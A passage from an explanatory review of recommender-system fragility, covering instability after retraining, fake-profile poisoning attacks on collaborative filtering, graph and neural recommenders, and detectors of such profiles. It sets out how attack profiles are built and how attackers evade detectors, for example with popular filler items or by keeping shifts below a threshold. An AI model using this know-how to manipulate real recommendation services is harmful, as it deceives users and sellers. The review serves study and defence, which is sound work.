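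The choice of replacement item had some effect. When the researchers replaced the item in the same CASPER-chosen interaction with a random, a popular or an unpopular one, LatentCross scored 0.607, 0.544 and 0.519 respectively. These are averages of three runs, so the last two may not really differ.

Deleting an interaction moves every later one up one place, which would change nearly all the batches the model processes, but this shift is unlikely to be the main reason the recommendations change. Replacement moves nothing, yet replacing a random user's first item gave LatentCross an RBO of 0.842, slightly lower than the 0.856 for deletion.

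#### What a new seed does

Oh and colleagues did not compare two models trained on the same data with different seeds, although they repeated their experiments with several seeds and could have done so without training any more models. Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for the attention model SASRec and the recurrent model GRU4Rec in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*. They also removed ten interactions from every user's history while keeping the seed fixed. The table gives the average Jaccard scores for the top 20 items.

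| Change | SASRec, MovieLens-1M | GRU4Rec, Foursquare New York |
|---|---|---|
| New seed, same data | 0.569 | 0.083 |
| Ten interactions removed from the start | 0.368 | 0.075 |
| Ten removed from the middle | 0.356 | 0.074 |
| Ten removed from the end | 0.106 | 0.062 |

Two GRU4Rec runs on identical data shared only about three of 20 recommended items. Removing thousands of interactions hardly reduced this overlap, so nearly all the change could have come from variation between training runs. With SASRec, about 14 of the 20 items stayed the same when only the seed changed, but only about four did when interactions were removed from the end, so the missing data clearly had an effect beyond that of the seed. However, these removals were far larger than the change Oh and colleagues made, and the seed comparison used only one pair of runs for each model and dataset.

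Betello and colleagues found that removing the latest interactions did the most damage, and they note that this contradicts Oh and colleagues' result. The two results may be compatible. A user's latest interactions are the best predictors of what that user will do next, so removing them from everyone's history destroys useful information. Changing a single early interaction loses little information but can disturb a long chain of later updates.

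An experimenter could separate the two effects by training three models with the same seed: one on the original data, one on the same data with a single weight altered slightly, and one on data with one interaction changed. Only the change beyond what the altered weight produces, averaged over many repetitions, would reflect the interaction's content. Nobody seems to have run this test on a recommender. Without it, the 2022 results show that retrained recommenders are fragile, but not that one person's behaviour has much specific influence on everyone else's recommendations.

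Simpler recommenders may have less of this problem. In *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty*, Schmidt and Hahn (2020) varied two settings of the model that Dean, Rich and Recht used to study reachability. Most versions made very similar sets of items available to users.

### Different lists, equal accuracy

Deleting one random interaction hardly changed the accuracy of the models Oh and colleagues tested. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the item the user chose next, fell from 0.8250 to 0.8241 for LSTM and stayed at 0.8212 for TiSASRec. The share of cases in which the chosen item ranked in the top ten changed by at most 0.0032 for any of the four models.

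Training rewards a model for placing the user's next item near the top, but it doesn't determine the order of the other items. Two models can therefore rank the same item first and fill the other nine places in a top-ten list differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) describes the general problem, in which models of almost equal accuracy give conflicting predictions about the same person. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) reports an example from drug research. Three models that differed only in their random seeds had nearly equal accuracy, but each pair shared, on average, only about two of their ten recommended molecules.

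Changing only the random seed can also change a recommender's accuracy. *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023) tested recommenders that use graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between items. One model's mean reciprocal rank was 0.159 with the worst seed and 0.250 with the best. These are the extremes of many seeds, so two typical runs would differ less.

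If both lists are equally good, it is unclear whether it matters which one a user gets. Oh and colleagues argue that it does matter when the recommendation is a medical treatment, because the patient receives only one of the two. They suggest that perhaps nobody should follow a recommendation that unrelated changes can easily alter. This is a good reason to distrust a model that recommends treatments, but it applies equally when the change comes from a new random seed. For songs, an unstable list may even be welcome, since it offers more variety without reducing accuracy.

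### Users with poor recommendations

Oh and colleagues also divided users by how accurately the model predicted their next items. With LatentCross on Foursquare and LastFM, the top-ten lists changed most for the 20% of users with the least accurate predictions and least for the 20% with the most accurate. On Foursquare, this pattern held for every method they used to choose the deleted interaction. In their 2024 paper, Oh and colleagues found the same pattern with BERT4Rec on LastFM and reported a 143% relative difference in stability between the two groups.

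This is probably because the model's scores are closer together for these users. Suppose retraining moves every score up or down by as much as 0.1. A user whose tenth item leads the eleventh by 0.5 keeps the same top ten. If another user's fifth to thirtieth items all have nearly equal scores, six of the top ten can change.

The later paper cites the 2022 study when it says that these effects may fall more heavily on certain demographic groups, but that study grouped people only by how accurate the model was for them, so it provides no direct evidence about demographics. People with unusual tastes may well be among those affected, because the model has fewer similar users to learn from. The harm to them is also hard to judge, since replacing one poor list with another harms a user less than losing a good one.

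### Why this is a poor weapon

Unlike an attack on a target user, a single change of this kind harms recommendations without favoring any particular outcome. A seller who deletes an old interaction will reshuffle thousands of recommendation lists, but the seller's product is as likely to fall as to rise. To control the result, the seller would need a copy of the system and its training data, and would have to retrain the copy with one possible edit after another until one happened to help. That edit would probably stop working if the operator trained the system with a different random seed.

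Oh and colleagues suggest that an adversary could use CASPER to make everyone's recommendations unstable. The adversary would not need to control which items are recommended. But if the operator already retrains the model every night with a new random seed, users' lists may change about as much from retraining alone, in which case the attack would add little.

Larger disturbances can also change recommendations without pushing them in a particular direction. In *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, Betello (2024) added fake users equal to 1% to 20% of the number of real users. The fake users chose random, popular or unpopular items, or items from a single genre. Accuracy for real users stayed fairly stable, while the Jaccard score fell to about 0.35 on MovieLens-1M and close to 0 for SASRec on Foursquare Tokyo. Yet the fake users didn't promote the kinds of items they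 chose. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, popular films made up 5.73% of recommendations before the attack and 5.68% after fake users had favoured them. The paper doesn't compare models trained with different random seeds, so the low Jaccard scores may partly reflect ordinary variation from retraining.

### Newer recommenders

Attention models have often been more stable than recurrent ones. SASRec had higher Jaccard scores than GRU4Rec on all four datasets when Betello and colleagues changed the seed, and TiSASRec was more stable than LSTM when Oh and colleagues changed one interaction. But LatentCross, a recurrent model, was the most stable of the four models Oh and colleagues tested under random changes and the least stable under changes chosen by CASPER. Xu, Zhu and Ng (2025) point out in *Multi-Item-Query Attention for Stable Sequential Recommendation* that many attention models give a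 special role to the user's most recent item, so a single mistaken click can distort their predictions. Their alternative draws on several items and predicts more accurately.

No study published by October 2026 appears to have retrained a graph or language-model recommender after changing one interaction and compared users' recommendation lists before and after. Recent tests usually measure something else. *LLM-driven Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) adds false interactions equal to 5% to 30% of the training data and reports accuracy, which can stay steady even when the lists change. *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation* (2024) adds and deletes interactions in graph recommenders but measures fairness between groups. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) changes the user history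 and item descriptions in a language model's prompt but does not retrain the model.

If a language model has fixed weights and its prompt contains only the user's own history and a fixed set of items, nobody else's interactions can affect its recommendations. In that respect it is safer than any of the systems above, but its lists can still vary. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) cites measurements in which researchers gave the same model the same prompt repeatedly on one day. The sets of brands it recommended had average Jaccard scores of only 0.50 to 0.61.

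In practice, another recommender often chooses the candidates, and that stage may depend on everyone's data. *Ranked by Position* (2026) studies systems in which a graph recommender finds candidates and a language model orders them, and it treats the language model's sensitivity to the candidates' initial order as something an attacker could exploit. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) measured this sensitivity by giving two rerankers the same 20 candidates in different orders. Average accuracy did not change significantly, but the item the user went on to choose moved into or out of the top ten for 27% of users with one reranker and 35% with the other. A changed interaction that only swapped some candidates in the first stage could therefore have a much larger effect on the final list, although nobody seems to have tested this with the two stages together.

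## Fake profiles that promote or demote an item

An attacker can create fake profiles and choose their ratings to promote or demote a particular item. Random changes to the data are of little use to a seller because they reshuffle recommendation lists without favouring any product.

Promotion means getting the target item recommended to more people, and demotion means getting it recommended to fewer. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, call these "push" and "nuke" attacks. In untargeted disruption, the attacker wants to change the system's predictions as much as possible and doesn't care which items gain or lose.

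In the small example, it took two new accounts to promote X past A, but one new account that gives A a 1 is enough to demote A. The mean of A's ratings falls from 3.5 to 2.67, and B takes first place. Promoting X also demotes A indirectly, because A loses its place on a one-item list. For this reason, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, treat demotion as a special case of promotion and test only promotion. But the two can take very different amounts of effort, because an attacker promoting an obscure item has to lift it above nearly everything else in the catalogue, while a popular item drops off a list as soon as a few close rivals pass it.

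### Prediction shift and hit ratio

Researchers usually measure success in one of two ways:

prediction shift = average over users of (predicted rating after the attack − predicted rating before it)

hit ratio = number of users whose top-K list contains the target item / number of users.

In the small example, each added rating of 5 for X increases the prediction shift, but the hit ratio for a one-item list changes only when X ranks above A. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) reports both measures because an item may still rank too low for anyone to see it, even after a large shift.

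A hit ratio is easier to interpret when compared with the average for all items. If every user gets a list of ten recommendations, the hit ratios of all the items add up to ten, so in a catalogue of 1,682 films the average is 10/1,682, or about 0.006. An attack that raises an obscure film's hit ratio from almost zero to 0.006 makes the system recommend it as often as the average film.

Neither measure allows for an attacker with several aims. Burke and colleagues suggest multiplying each possible recommendation's value to the attacker by the recommendation's probability and adding up the results. The attack's payoff is the increase in this total. Suppose X's seller values a recommendation of X at 1 and a recommendation of A, its main competitor, at −1. At beta = 1, editing one rating of X from 3 to 5 raises the total from −0.165 to 0.061, a payoff of 0.226. X's higher probability accounts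 for 0.145 of this, and A's lower probability accounts for the rest.

### What goes into a fake profile

A fake profile gives the target item the highest rating to promote it or the lowest to demote it. It may also rate selected items, which the attacker picks to make the profile resemble those of particular users. Any other ratings are filler.

The early studies used fixed recipes for these parts. The table describes the versions for promotion.

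| Template | Selected items | Ratings of filler items | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random, centred on the mean of all ratings | The overall mean rating |
| Average | None | Close to each item's own mean | The mean rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Very popular items, rated as high as possible | As in the random template | Which items are popular |
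| Segment | Items that a certain group likes, rated as high as possible | As low as possible | What the group likes |

Mobasher and colleagues distinguish an attack's knowledge cost, the effort of learning about the system and its users, from its execution cost, the effort of entering the ratings. In its original form, the random template needs almost no knowledge, but each profile contains a rating for every item in the catalogue. In MovieLens-100K, each profile would need 1,682 ratings, while the average real user has rated 106 films.

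Lam and Riedl tested the random and average templates in 2004, in *Shilling recommender systems for fun and profit*. According to Burke and colleagues, they found that average profiles were significantly more effective than random ones, and that the method that compares items was generally more robust to both than the method that compares users. They also found that an effective attack may not noticeably reduce the system's overall accuracy, so an operator who monitors only accuracy could miss it.

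Mobasher and colleagues ran similar tests on MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users. They promoted 50 films, one at a time, and measured the effect on a sample of about 50 users. Neither average nor bandwagon profiles did very well against the method that compares items, but bandwagon profiles did nearly as well as average profiles and required the attacker to know much less.

This happens because the method measures similarity by subtracting each person's mean from their ratings, then checking whether the same people rate two films above or below their mean. Suppose an average profile gives the target film a 5 and nine filler films their usual ratings, which average 3.5. The profile's mean is 3.65, so the target is 1.35 above it and a typical filler film is 0.15 below it. The profile is then slight evidence that the target and that filler film appeal to different people, which is the opposite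 of what the attacker wants.

### Attacks aimed at a group of users

The segment template avoids this problem. Suppose a fake profile gives a 5 to the target film and three popular horror films, and a 1 to six other films. Its mean rating is 2.6, so its ratings for the target and the horror films are all 2.4 above the mean. Each fake profile makes the target look more similar to the horror films. The recommender will therefore predict a high rating for the target from people who gave the horror films 5s.

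Mobasher and colleagues took five films from public lists of popular horror films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They targeted users who had given at least three of these films a 4 or 5. The attack had some effect on users in general but a much larger one on this group. The paper gives the results only in charts, and the limits of their scales give only a rough idea of the difference. The scale for hit ratios ends at about 0.03 in the chart for average and bandwagon profiles, and at 0.6 in the chart for segment profiles, where there were only 1% as many fake profiles as real ones, or about nine. An attack using Harrison Ford's films had similar results.

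The effect was stronger for more narrowly defined groups. It was largest among people who liked three of the five horror films, but still strong among those who liked two.

Targeting a group takes less knowledge than targeting one user because the attacker doesn't need to know what any particular person likes. An earlier version of the attack, which Mobasher and colleagues call the favourite item attack, was effective against a single user but required a list of films that the user had rated highly. For a group, a magazine's list of the best horror films may be enough. Targeting a group also suits the attacker's purpose, since the author of a children's fantasy book gains little from having it recommended to readers of gardening books.

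Matrix factorisation has a similar weakness. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, found that items with few ratings from the targeted group were the most exposed. Their attacker needs to know the group's average ratings, which is more information than a list of popular films.

An example with two-number vectors shows why. Suppose every horror fan has the vector (1, 0) and everyone else has (0, 1). A film has 270 ratings, all of them 3, but only three come from horror fans. The film's vector is (3, 3). Two fake accounts with the vector (1, 0) then give it a 5. The first number becomes the mean of 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5, which is 3.8, and the second stays at 3. The film's predicted rating for horror fans rises by 0.8, as much as if it had only three ratings, while the mean of all its ratings rises by less than 0.02.

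This example shows that popularity protects an item only among the kinds of people who have rated it, which qualifies the first section's claim that popular items are hard to move. Real users' tastes overlap, so groups are never as separate as in this example, but a film with thousands of ratings from one group may still be easy to promote to another.

### Choosing profiles by optimisation

The templates use the same recipe whatever the recommender. An attacker who knows how the system learns could instead look for the profiles that work best against it. This is a problem on two levels:

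choose fake ratings F to maximise outcome(model(F)),

where model(F) = the model that minimises the training error on the real ratings and F together.

The system solves the inner problem every time it trains, so the attacker, who solves the outer one, has to anticipate how the system will respond to each choice of F. The attacker can't try every choice, because in MovieLens-100K there are about 5 × 10²⁵ ways to pick ten filler films for a single profile, and testing each of them properly would require retraining the model.

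Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, set up the problem in this way for matrix factorisation. Their attacker can add a limited number of fake profiles, each with a limited number of ratings within a fixed range, and can have any of these goals:

- Disruption maximises the sum of squared changes in the predictions for all the ratings that users haven't given.
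- Promotion maximises the sum of all users' predicted ratings of the target item. A negative weight turns this into demotion.
- A mixed goal combines the two with weights. If the weight on disruption is negative, the attacker tries to promote the item while disturbing other predictions as little as possible, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace".

The attack repeatedly adjusts the fake ratings in the direction that improves the outcome for the attacker. Finding this direction requires calculating how the trained model would respond to a small change in each fake rating. At the end of training, no small change to the model's vectors would reduce the error. This condition gives equations that link the vectors to the ratings, and the attacker can use them to calculate the response without retraining the model.

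Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and all the data, to test the worst case. In tests on a MovieLens collection with 138,000 users, their optimised profiles did more damage than profiles with random items and ratings, and raised the target film's predicted rating more.

#### An inexact gradient

Tang, Wen and Wang criticised earlier attacks in 2020 for computing the gradient inexactly. Li and colleagues' published formulas illustrate the problem. They assume that real users' vectors don't respond to fake ratings at all. If a fake account with the vector v rates an item, the formulas change that item's vector by

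(PᵀP + λI)⁻¹ v

for each star added to the rating. This is the leverage formula from the section on target users, with a penalty included. The formulas leave out the indirect effect of a filler rating, which changes the fake account's own vector and so changes what its rating of the target item implies. Taken literally, they give every filler rating a slope of zero when the attacker's only goal is to promote one item, so the search would never adjust the filler ratings. The code may have done more than the printed formulas.

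The indirect effect can be large. Suppose a new account in the small example rates A, B and X, and gives X a 5. The system calculates the account's vector from these three ratings, then solves for X's vector again.

| Ratings of A and B | Account's vector | New score of X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1.53 | 3.12 |
| 3.5 and 3.25 (their predicted scores) | 1.19 | 3.39 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.68 | 3.58 |

The account always gives X a 5, but that 5 raises X's score most when it comes from a user who dislikes the other films. The score peaks when the account's vector is about 0.70 and falls on either side. The earlier result that the most damaging ratings are always 1s and 5s therefore doesn't extend to filler ratings, because it assumed a fixed adversary vector.

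#### The wrong objective for top-K lists

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, describe Li and colleagues' attacks as unsatisfactory against systems that show top-K lists. One likely reason is that the promotion goal adds up predicted ratings without considering who will see the item. Suppose one attack raises an item's predicted rating from 1 to 2 for 1,000 people, and another raises it from 3.9 to 4.1 for 100 people whose lists require a predicted rating of at least 4. The first attack adds 1,000 to the total and the second adds 20, but only the second puts the item on anyone's list.

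### Graph-based recommenders

Fang and colleagues' 2018 attack is designed to maximise the hit ratio directly. It targets recommenders that treat users and items as points in a graph and each rating as a link between a user and an item. To recommend items to a user, the system simulates a random walk starting at that user. At each step, the walk either jumps back to the start, with a probability of 0.3 in most of the experiments, or follows a link, favouring links with higher ratings. The system then recommends the items that the walk visits most often among those the user hasn't rated.

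A fake profile adds routes to the target item. The walk can go from a real user to a film they have rated, then to a fake user who has rated the same film, and then to the target.

The hit ratio is hard to optimise because it doesn't change until the target enters a user's list. Fang and colleagues replace it with a smooth penalty that grows when items on a user's list rank above the target. They add one fake user at a time, find the links to items that reduce the penalty most, and keep the items with the strongest links as fillers. The optimisation selects only the items, and the fake user's rating of each one is drawn from the same range as real users' ratings of it.

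The researchers tested the attack on MovieLens-100K and on a set of Amazon video ratings, with ten filler items per profile. In the most striking result, adding fake users equal to 1% of the real ones raised the hit ratio of unpopular Amazon videos, those with no more than five ratings, about 580-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.0576.

The multiple is imprecise because the initial hit ratio, 0.0001, is rounded to four decimal places. The true multiple could be anywhere from about 380 to 1,150. With 5,073 users, a hit ratio of 0.0001 means that the video was on about 0.5 users' lists on average. Random profiles raised the hit ratio to 0.0317, so choosing the fillers carefully less than doubled the effect of a very simple attack. With 5% fake users, the optimised profiles reached 0.2845 and the random ones 0.2500.

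On MovieLens-100K, adding 1% fake users raised the hit ratio of unpopular films from 0 to only 0.0042, and the template attacks all left it at 0. Fang and colleagues suggest that the Amazon data were easier to attack because they contain few ratings per user and item. The average video has 4.5 ratings, compared with 59 for the average film in MovieLens-100K. A fake user who rates an average video becomes one of five or six raters, so the random walk moves from that video to the fake user about 18% of the time, compared with less than 2% for an average film.

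The same percentage of fake users also meant 51 accounts for Amazon but only nine for MovieLens. Some effect was to be expected on Amazon, because an unpopular video with at most five ratings gained 51 more, all 5s, and became one of the most frequently rated items in the collection.

### Neural recommenders

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attack a model that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. Solving the two-level problem exactly would take too long, so they train an imitation of the target system and then continue its training with the added goal of recommending the target item to as many people as possible. The resulting model simulates the system after a successful attack. They use the items it would recommend to the fake user as fillers. Each time an item is used, it becomes less likely to be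 chosen again, so that the profiles don't all rate the same items.

In one test by Huang and colleagues, adding fake users equal to 5% of the real ones raised the hit ratio of unpopular musicians on the music service Last.fm from 0.0003 to 0.0161. Random profiles raised it to 0.0118. The researchers averaged the results over 30 rounds of training and testing the target system, which reduces the noise from retraining described in the previous section.

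The next table converts hit ratios for unpopular items into the number of real users who had the target item on their list of ten recommendations. The graph results are for attacks with 1% fake users, and the neural results are for attacks with 5%. The last column shows how many lists an average item would appear on.

| Recommender and data | Real users | Fake users | Before the attack | Random profiles | Optimised profiles | Average item |
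|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, Amazon video | 5,073 | 51 | 0.5 | 161 | 292 | 5 |
| Graph, MovieLens-100K | 943 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Neural, Last.fm | 701 | 35 | 0.2 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Neural, MovieLens-100K | 943 | 47 | 0 | 2 | 19 | 6 |
| Neural, MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 302 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 16 |

Only the attack on the Amazon data reached a large number of people. In every other row, the fake users outnumbered the real users who received the recommendation. The 302 fake profiles on MovieLens-1M made an unknown film about twice as visible as an average one. A seller might still want that much visibility, but it falls far short of controlling the recommendations.

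Huang and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' attack against the neural model. On MovieLens-1M, it achieved a hit ratio of 0.0029 for unpopular films, slightly below the 0.0034 for bandwagon profiles. Profiles optimised against one kind of recommender may therefore work no better than template profiles against another kind.

These results are all from 2021 or earlier, but researchers have continued to develop promotion attacks. *IndirectAD* (2025) calls its attacks practical in its full title. It cites earlier attacks, including some on graph neural networks and some that first extract a copy of a sequential recommender.

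### How realistic are the experiments?

The attackers in these studies usually know all the ratings, but an attack can be nearly as effective with partial knowledge. When Huang and colleagues' attacker knew only 30% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, the attack reached a hit ratio of 0.0092 for randomly chosen films, compared with 0.0099 with full knowledge. The attack also worked when the attacker had to guess the structure of the neural network. Fang and colleagues found that profiles designed for a graph-based recommender could also promote items in a recommender based on matrix factorisation.

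#### Numbers of accounts

It is hard to judge how the results would change with the size of the service, because researchers usually state the number of fake users as a percentage of real ones. One per cent is about nine fake accounts on a service with 943 users, but a million on a service with 100 million, and that many would be very difficult to create and run without being noticed.

But a larger service doesn't necessarily require proportionally more fake users. In the small example, two accounts put X above A for everyone with the fourth user's tastes, whether that is one person or a million. The number of accounts needed there depends on how many ratings X already has, and an obscure item may have only three even on a huge service. However, the item may have to outrank many more items on a larger service. Results from a few small datasets can't settle which effect is stronger, even if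 the percentage of fake users is increased.

The 302 fake users on MovieLens-1M each rated 31 films, for a total of 9,362 ratings. At the advertised price of $180 per 100 reviews mentioned in the first section, these ratings would cost almost $17,000 and put the film on 36 lists. Software could enter ratings much more cheaply than paid reviewers, but only if the service allowed it.

In the experiments, the researchers add the fake profiles directly to a file, so no account has to confirm a phone number, buy a product or wait before rating a second item. Mobasher and colleagues expected services to limit how fast a profile can grow, which would favour attacks that use a few short profiles. Fang and colleagues mention that a service could look for many accounts at the same internet address, and that an attacker can respond by spreading the accounts over several hijacked computers. The only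 defence they test, which the next section discusses, is a search for unusual patterns in the ratings.

#### What happens after the attack

The experiments also end too early to show how users would respond to the promoted film. The researchers add the fake profiles, train the model once or several times on the same data, and count how often the model recommends the film. On a real service, people would then watch the film and rate it themselves.

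In the small example, two 5s raise X to 3.8. If people who see the recommendation watch X and give it an honest 3, like its original raters, the third new rating brings it level with A and the fourth puts it below. The attack would soon stop working unless the attacker kept adding accounts. An attack promoting a product that people like might last much longer, because their honest ratings would help keep its average high.

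The opposite can happen in a system that records only whether someone interacted with an item. Huang and colleagues converted every rating to a 1 before training the neural model. In such a system, even a one-star rating from a real viewer counts in the promoted film's favor. A short burst of fake interactions could then start a rise in recommendations that continues without further attacks. None of these experiments measures either effect, so the hit ratios could overstate or understate the lasting result.

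#### Choice of target items

The averages also cover few target items. Fang and colleagues used ten of each type, and Huang and colleagues used five for MovieLens-1M. An average of four users per film on MovieLens-100K could mean that each of ten films reached four users or that one film reached 40 and the others none, a difference that matters more than the average to a seller with a single product.

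### When an item rises but users see little change

A recommender can be robust for items and not for users, or the other way round. For example, the Amazon attack multiplied the target video's hit ratio by about 580, but 94% of users still didn't have the video on their lists. The other 6% had one new item out of ten. If nothing else on their lists changed, the Jaccard score between the old and new lists is 9/11, which corresponds to a Hellinger distance of 0.32. Averaged over all users, the distance is 0.018.

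This figure is probably too low, because the fake profiles also rated filler items and may have moved some of those onto people's lists. Fang and colleagues don't report how much the rest of each list changed. An attacker who wanted to keep such changes small could pursue Li and colleagues' "light trace" goal, which is to promote an item while keeping other predictions stable.

A stability attack can change every user's recommendations while barely raising the hit ratio of any one item. Suppose a system shows one item to each of 1,000 users, and an attack replaces these with 1,000 different items that nobody was shown before. The Hellinger distance between the old and new recommendations is 1, the maximum, for every user. But each new item has a hit ratio of only 0.001, so a study that tracked one target item would probably report that the attack had failed.

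Limiting the change for every user gives some protection against promotion. If an attack can move at most one percentage point of probability in any user's recommendation distribution, it can't raise any item's average probability by more than one point. But a one-point gain can still be worth a lot to a seller, as in the earlier example of a hundredfold promotion.

A limit on the average does not protect individual users. Even if no item's average probability can rise by more than one percentage point, an attacker could raise one item from 0 to 100% for one user in every hundred. Attacks on groups come close to this. In the earlier example, two fake accounts raised a film's predicted rating by 0.8 for horror fans and did not change it for anyone else. If horror fans make up 5% of users, the average prediction shift is only 0.04.

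## Detecting fake profiles

Fake profiles can affect recommendations only if they are still in the data when the system trains its model, so an operator can try to find them first. A detector gives each account or batch of ratings a suspicion score, and the operator acts on those that score above a threshold. Most detectors look for traces that standard attack templates leave, and they often fail when an attacker stops leaving those traces.

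### Ratings that disagree with everyone else's

Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed a measure called rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) in 2005. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *A novel Kalman Filter based shilling attack detection algorithm*, describe it as the earliest feature for characterising how a user's ratings differ from other people's. For a user who has rated n items,

RDMA = (1/n) × sum over those items of |user's rating − item's mean rating| / number of ratings the item has.

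Dividing by the number of ratings gives more weight to disagreements about obscure items, which are the easiest to promote. The table compares an honest user with a fake profile that promotes film X and gives 3s in its other three ratings.

| Film | Number of ratings | Mean rating | Honest user | Fake profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 270 | 4.1 | 5 | 4 |
| Q | 270 | 3.8 | 3 | 4 |
| R | 270 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
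| S | 270 | 3.2 | 2 | Not rated |
| X | 4 | 3.5 | Not rated | 5 |
| RDMA | | | 0.003 | 0.094 |

The fake profile scores 30 times as high, almost entirely because of X. But an honest person who loved X and gave the same four ratings would also score 0.094.

An attacker can lower a fake profile's RDMA by adding filler ratings. With 165 like those for P, Q and R, it falls to 0.003, and the profile is about as long as the average one in MovieLens-1M. A larger attack can reverse the result. If 50 fake accounts give X a 5, its mean rises to 4.89. Each fake 5 then adds only 0.002 to the sum in the formula, while each of the three honest 3s adds 0.036.

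*Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) tests a classifier that combines RDMA with similar statistics. The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake account a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MovieLens-1M, the AUROC was 0.982 against a mixture of random, average and bandwagon profiles, but only 0.584 when most of the fakes' ratings were copied from real users.

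### Accounts that resemble one another

Fake profiles made from one template tend to have similar statistics, so some detectors compare profiles with one another. Mehta and Nejdl's method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in the ratings and gives each profile a coefficient for each pattern. Fake profiles with random filler ratings don't follow the patterns of real tastes, so their coefficients are all close to zero. The method flags the profiles whose coefficients are closest to zero.

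*Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) tested this method on MovieLens-100K with fake users equal to 5% of the real ones. The method caught all the fakes when average profiles took their filler from the most popular 60% of films, 58% when the filler came from the top 40%, and none when it came from the top 20%. Real people also tend to rate popular films, so the fake users stood out less. An attacker needs only a list of popular films to choose filler this way.

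The method also flags a fixed share of accounts, which was 10% in this test. Only 47 of the 990 accounts were fake, so even if the method ranked every fake above every honest user, 52 of the 99 flagged accounts would belong to honest users.

### Shifts in an item's vector

Shams and Leith's own method judges the effect of new ratings on an item instead of the accounts that gave them. Let q be the item's vector before a block of new ratings arrives, W a table with the new raters' vectors as its columns, and y the list of their ratings. The item's vector then changes by

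A⁻¹W (I + WᵀA⁻¹W)⁻¹ (y − Wᵀq),

where A is the sum of uuᵀ over the vectors u of everyone who had already rated the item, plus the usual penalty. The last bracket is the difference between the new ratings and the system's predictions. In the small example, X has three raters and a vector of 3. If we leave out the penalty, a newcomer's 5 changes the vector by 1/3 × 3/4 × (5 − 3) = 0.5, while a 3 would leave it unchanged.

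The method works as follows:

1. Group users with similar tastes, and choose one group at random as a reference.
2. Record the distance between the item's vector and the group's vector.
3. When a block of new ratings arrives, calculate the item's new vector and its distance from the group.
4. If the distance has grown by more than 0.07, leave the block out of training.

The accounts remain, so a person whose ratings are wrongly rejected still receives recommendations.

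As printed, the rule rejects new ratings only when they increase the distance between X and the reference group. Suppose the group has the vector 1 and X is at 3. Two new 5s move X away from the group to 3.8, so the system rejects them, but two new 1s move X closer to the group, to 2.2, so it accepts them. The rule could therefore miss an attempt to demote X, which an operator could fix by checking for movement in any direction. Shams and Leith tested only promotion.

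With 5% fake users, the method caught every block of fake ratings from average profiles on two MovieLens datasets and a Netflix dataset, whichever popular films the attacker used as filler. It did less well when attackers also disguised the target rating by giving a 4 instead of a 5. On MovieLens-100K, it caught 86% of these disguised blocks from average profiles and 65% from random ones, compared with 51% and 19% for a rival method based on prediction errors. Catching nearly all the disguised blocks would have meant rejecting about 35% of honest blocks too.

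The method failed when the number of fake users was less than 1% of the number of real ones. Shams and Leith argue that such attacks are too weak to matter, but they tested only items with at least 20 to 25 honest ratings from each user group. An item with three ratings has no stable vector to compare with, and two fake accounts may be enough to promote it. Shams and Leith suggest collecting an item's first ratings from critics or randomly chosen users, and ignoring unsolicited ratings until there are enough.

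The tests covered two known disguises, popular filler items and lower target ratings, but no attack designed against the method itself. An attacker who knew the threshold could keep each shift just below it. If the operator always compares the item with its original position, small shifts can't add up indefinitely, but the system will eventually reject real changes in opinion too. If the operator updates the reference point, a patient attacker could keep moving the item.

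### How many flagged accounts are fake?

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 1% are fake. A detector with 95% recall catches 950 of the 1,000 fakes. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 honest users. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, is

950 / (950 + 1,980) = 32%.

Two out of three flagged accounts belong to honest people. The detector classifies 98% of all accounts correctly, but because only 1% are fake, flagging none would be correct for 99%.

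Precision falls further when fakes are rarer. If only 0.1% of accounts are fake, the same detector flags 95 fakes and 1,998 honest users, a precision of under 5%. To reach 90% precision when 1% of accounts are fake, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

### Recent detectors

#### SemanticShield

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model to judge whether the items in a profile make sense together. The system first selects profiles that closely resemble another profile or contain an unusually large share of unpopular items, and treats the rest as genuine. The model then reads the titles and descriptions of the items in each selected profile and labels the profile real or fake. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for missing a fake profile than for labelling a real profile fake.

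They tested it on MovieLens-1M, the news dataset MIND and Amazon clothing reviews, with one fake user for every 100 real ones. The six attacks were random profiles, bandwagon profiles and four methods that use machine learning. The table gives averages over these attacks, and the precision figures are calculated from the other two rates. CBS is an older method that spreads suspicion between accounts through their shared behaviour.

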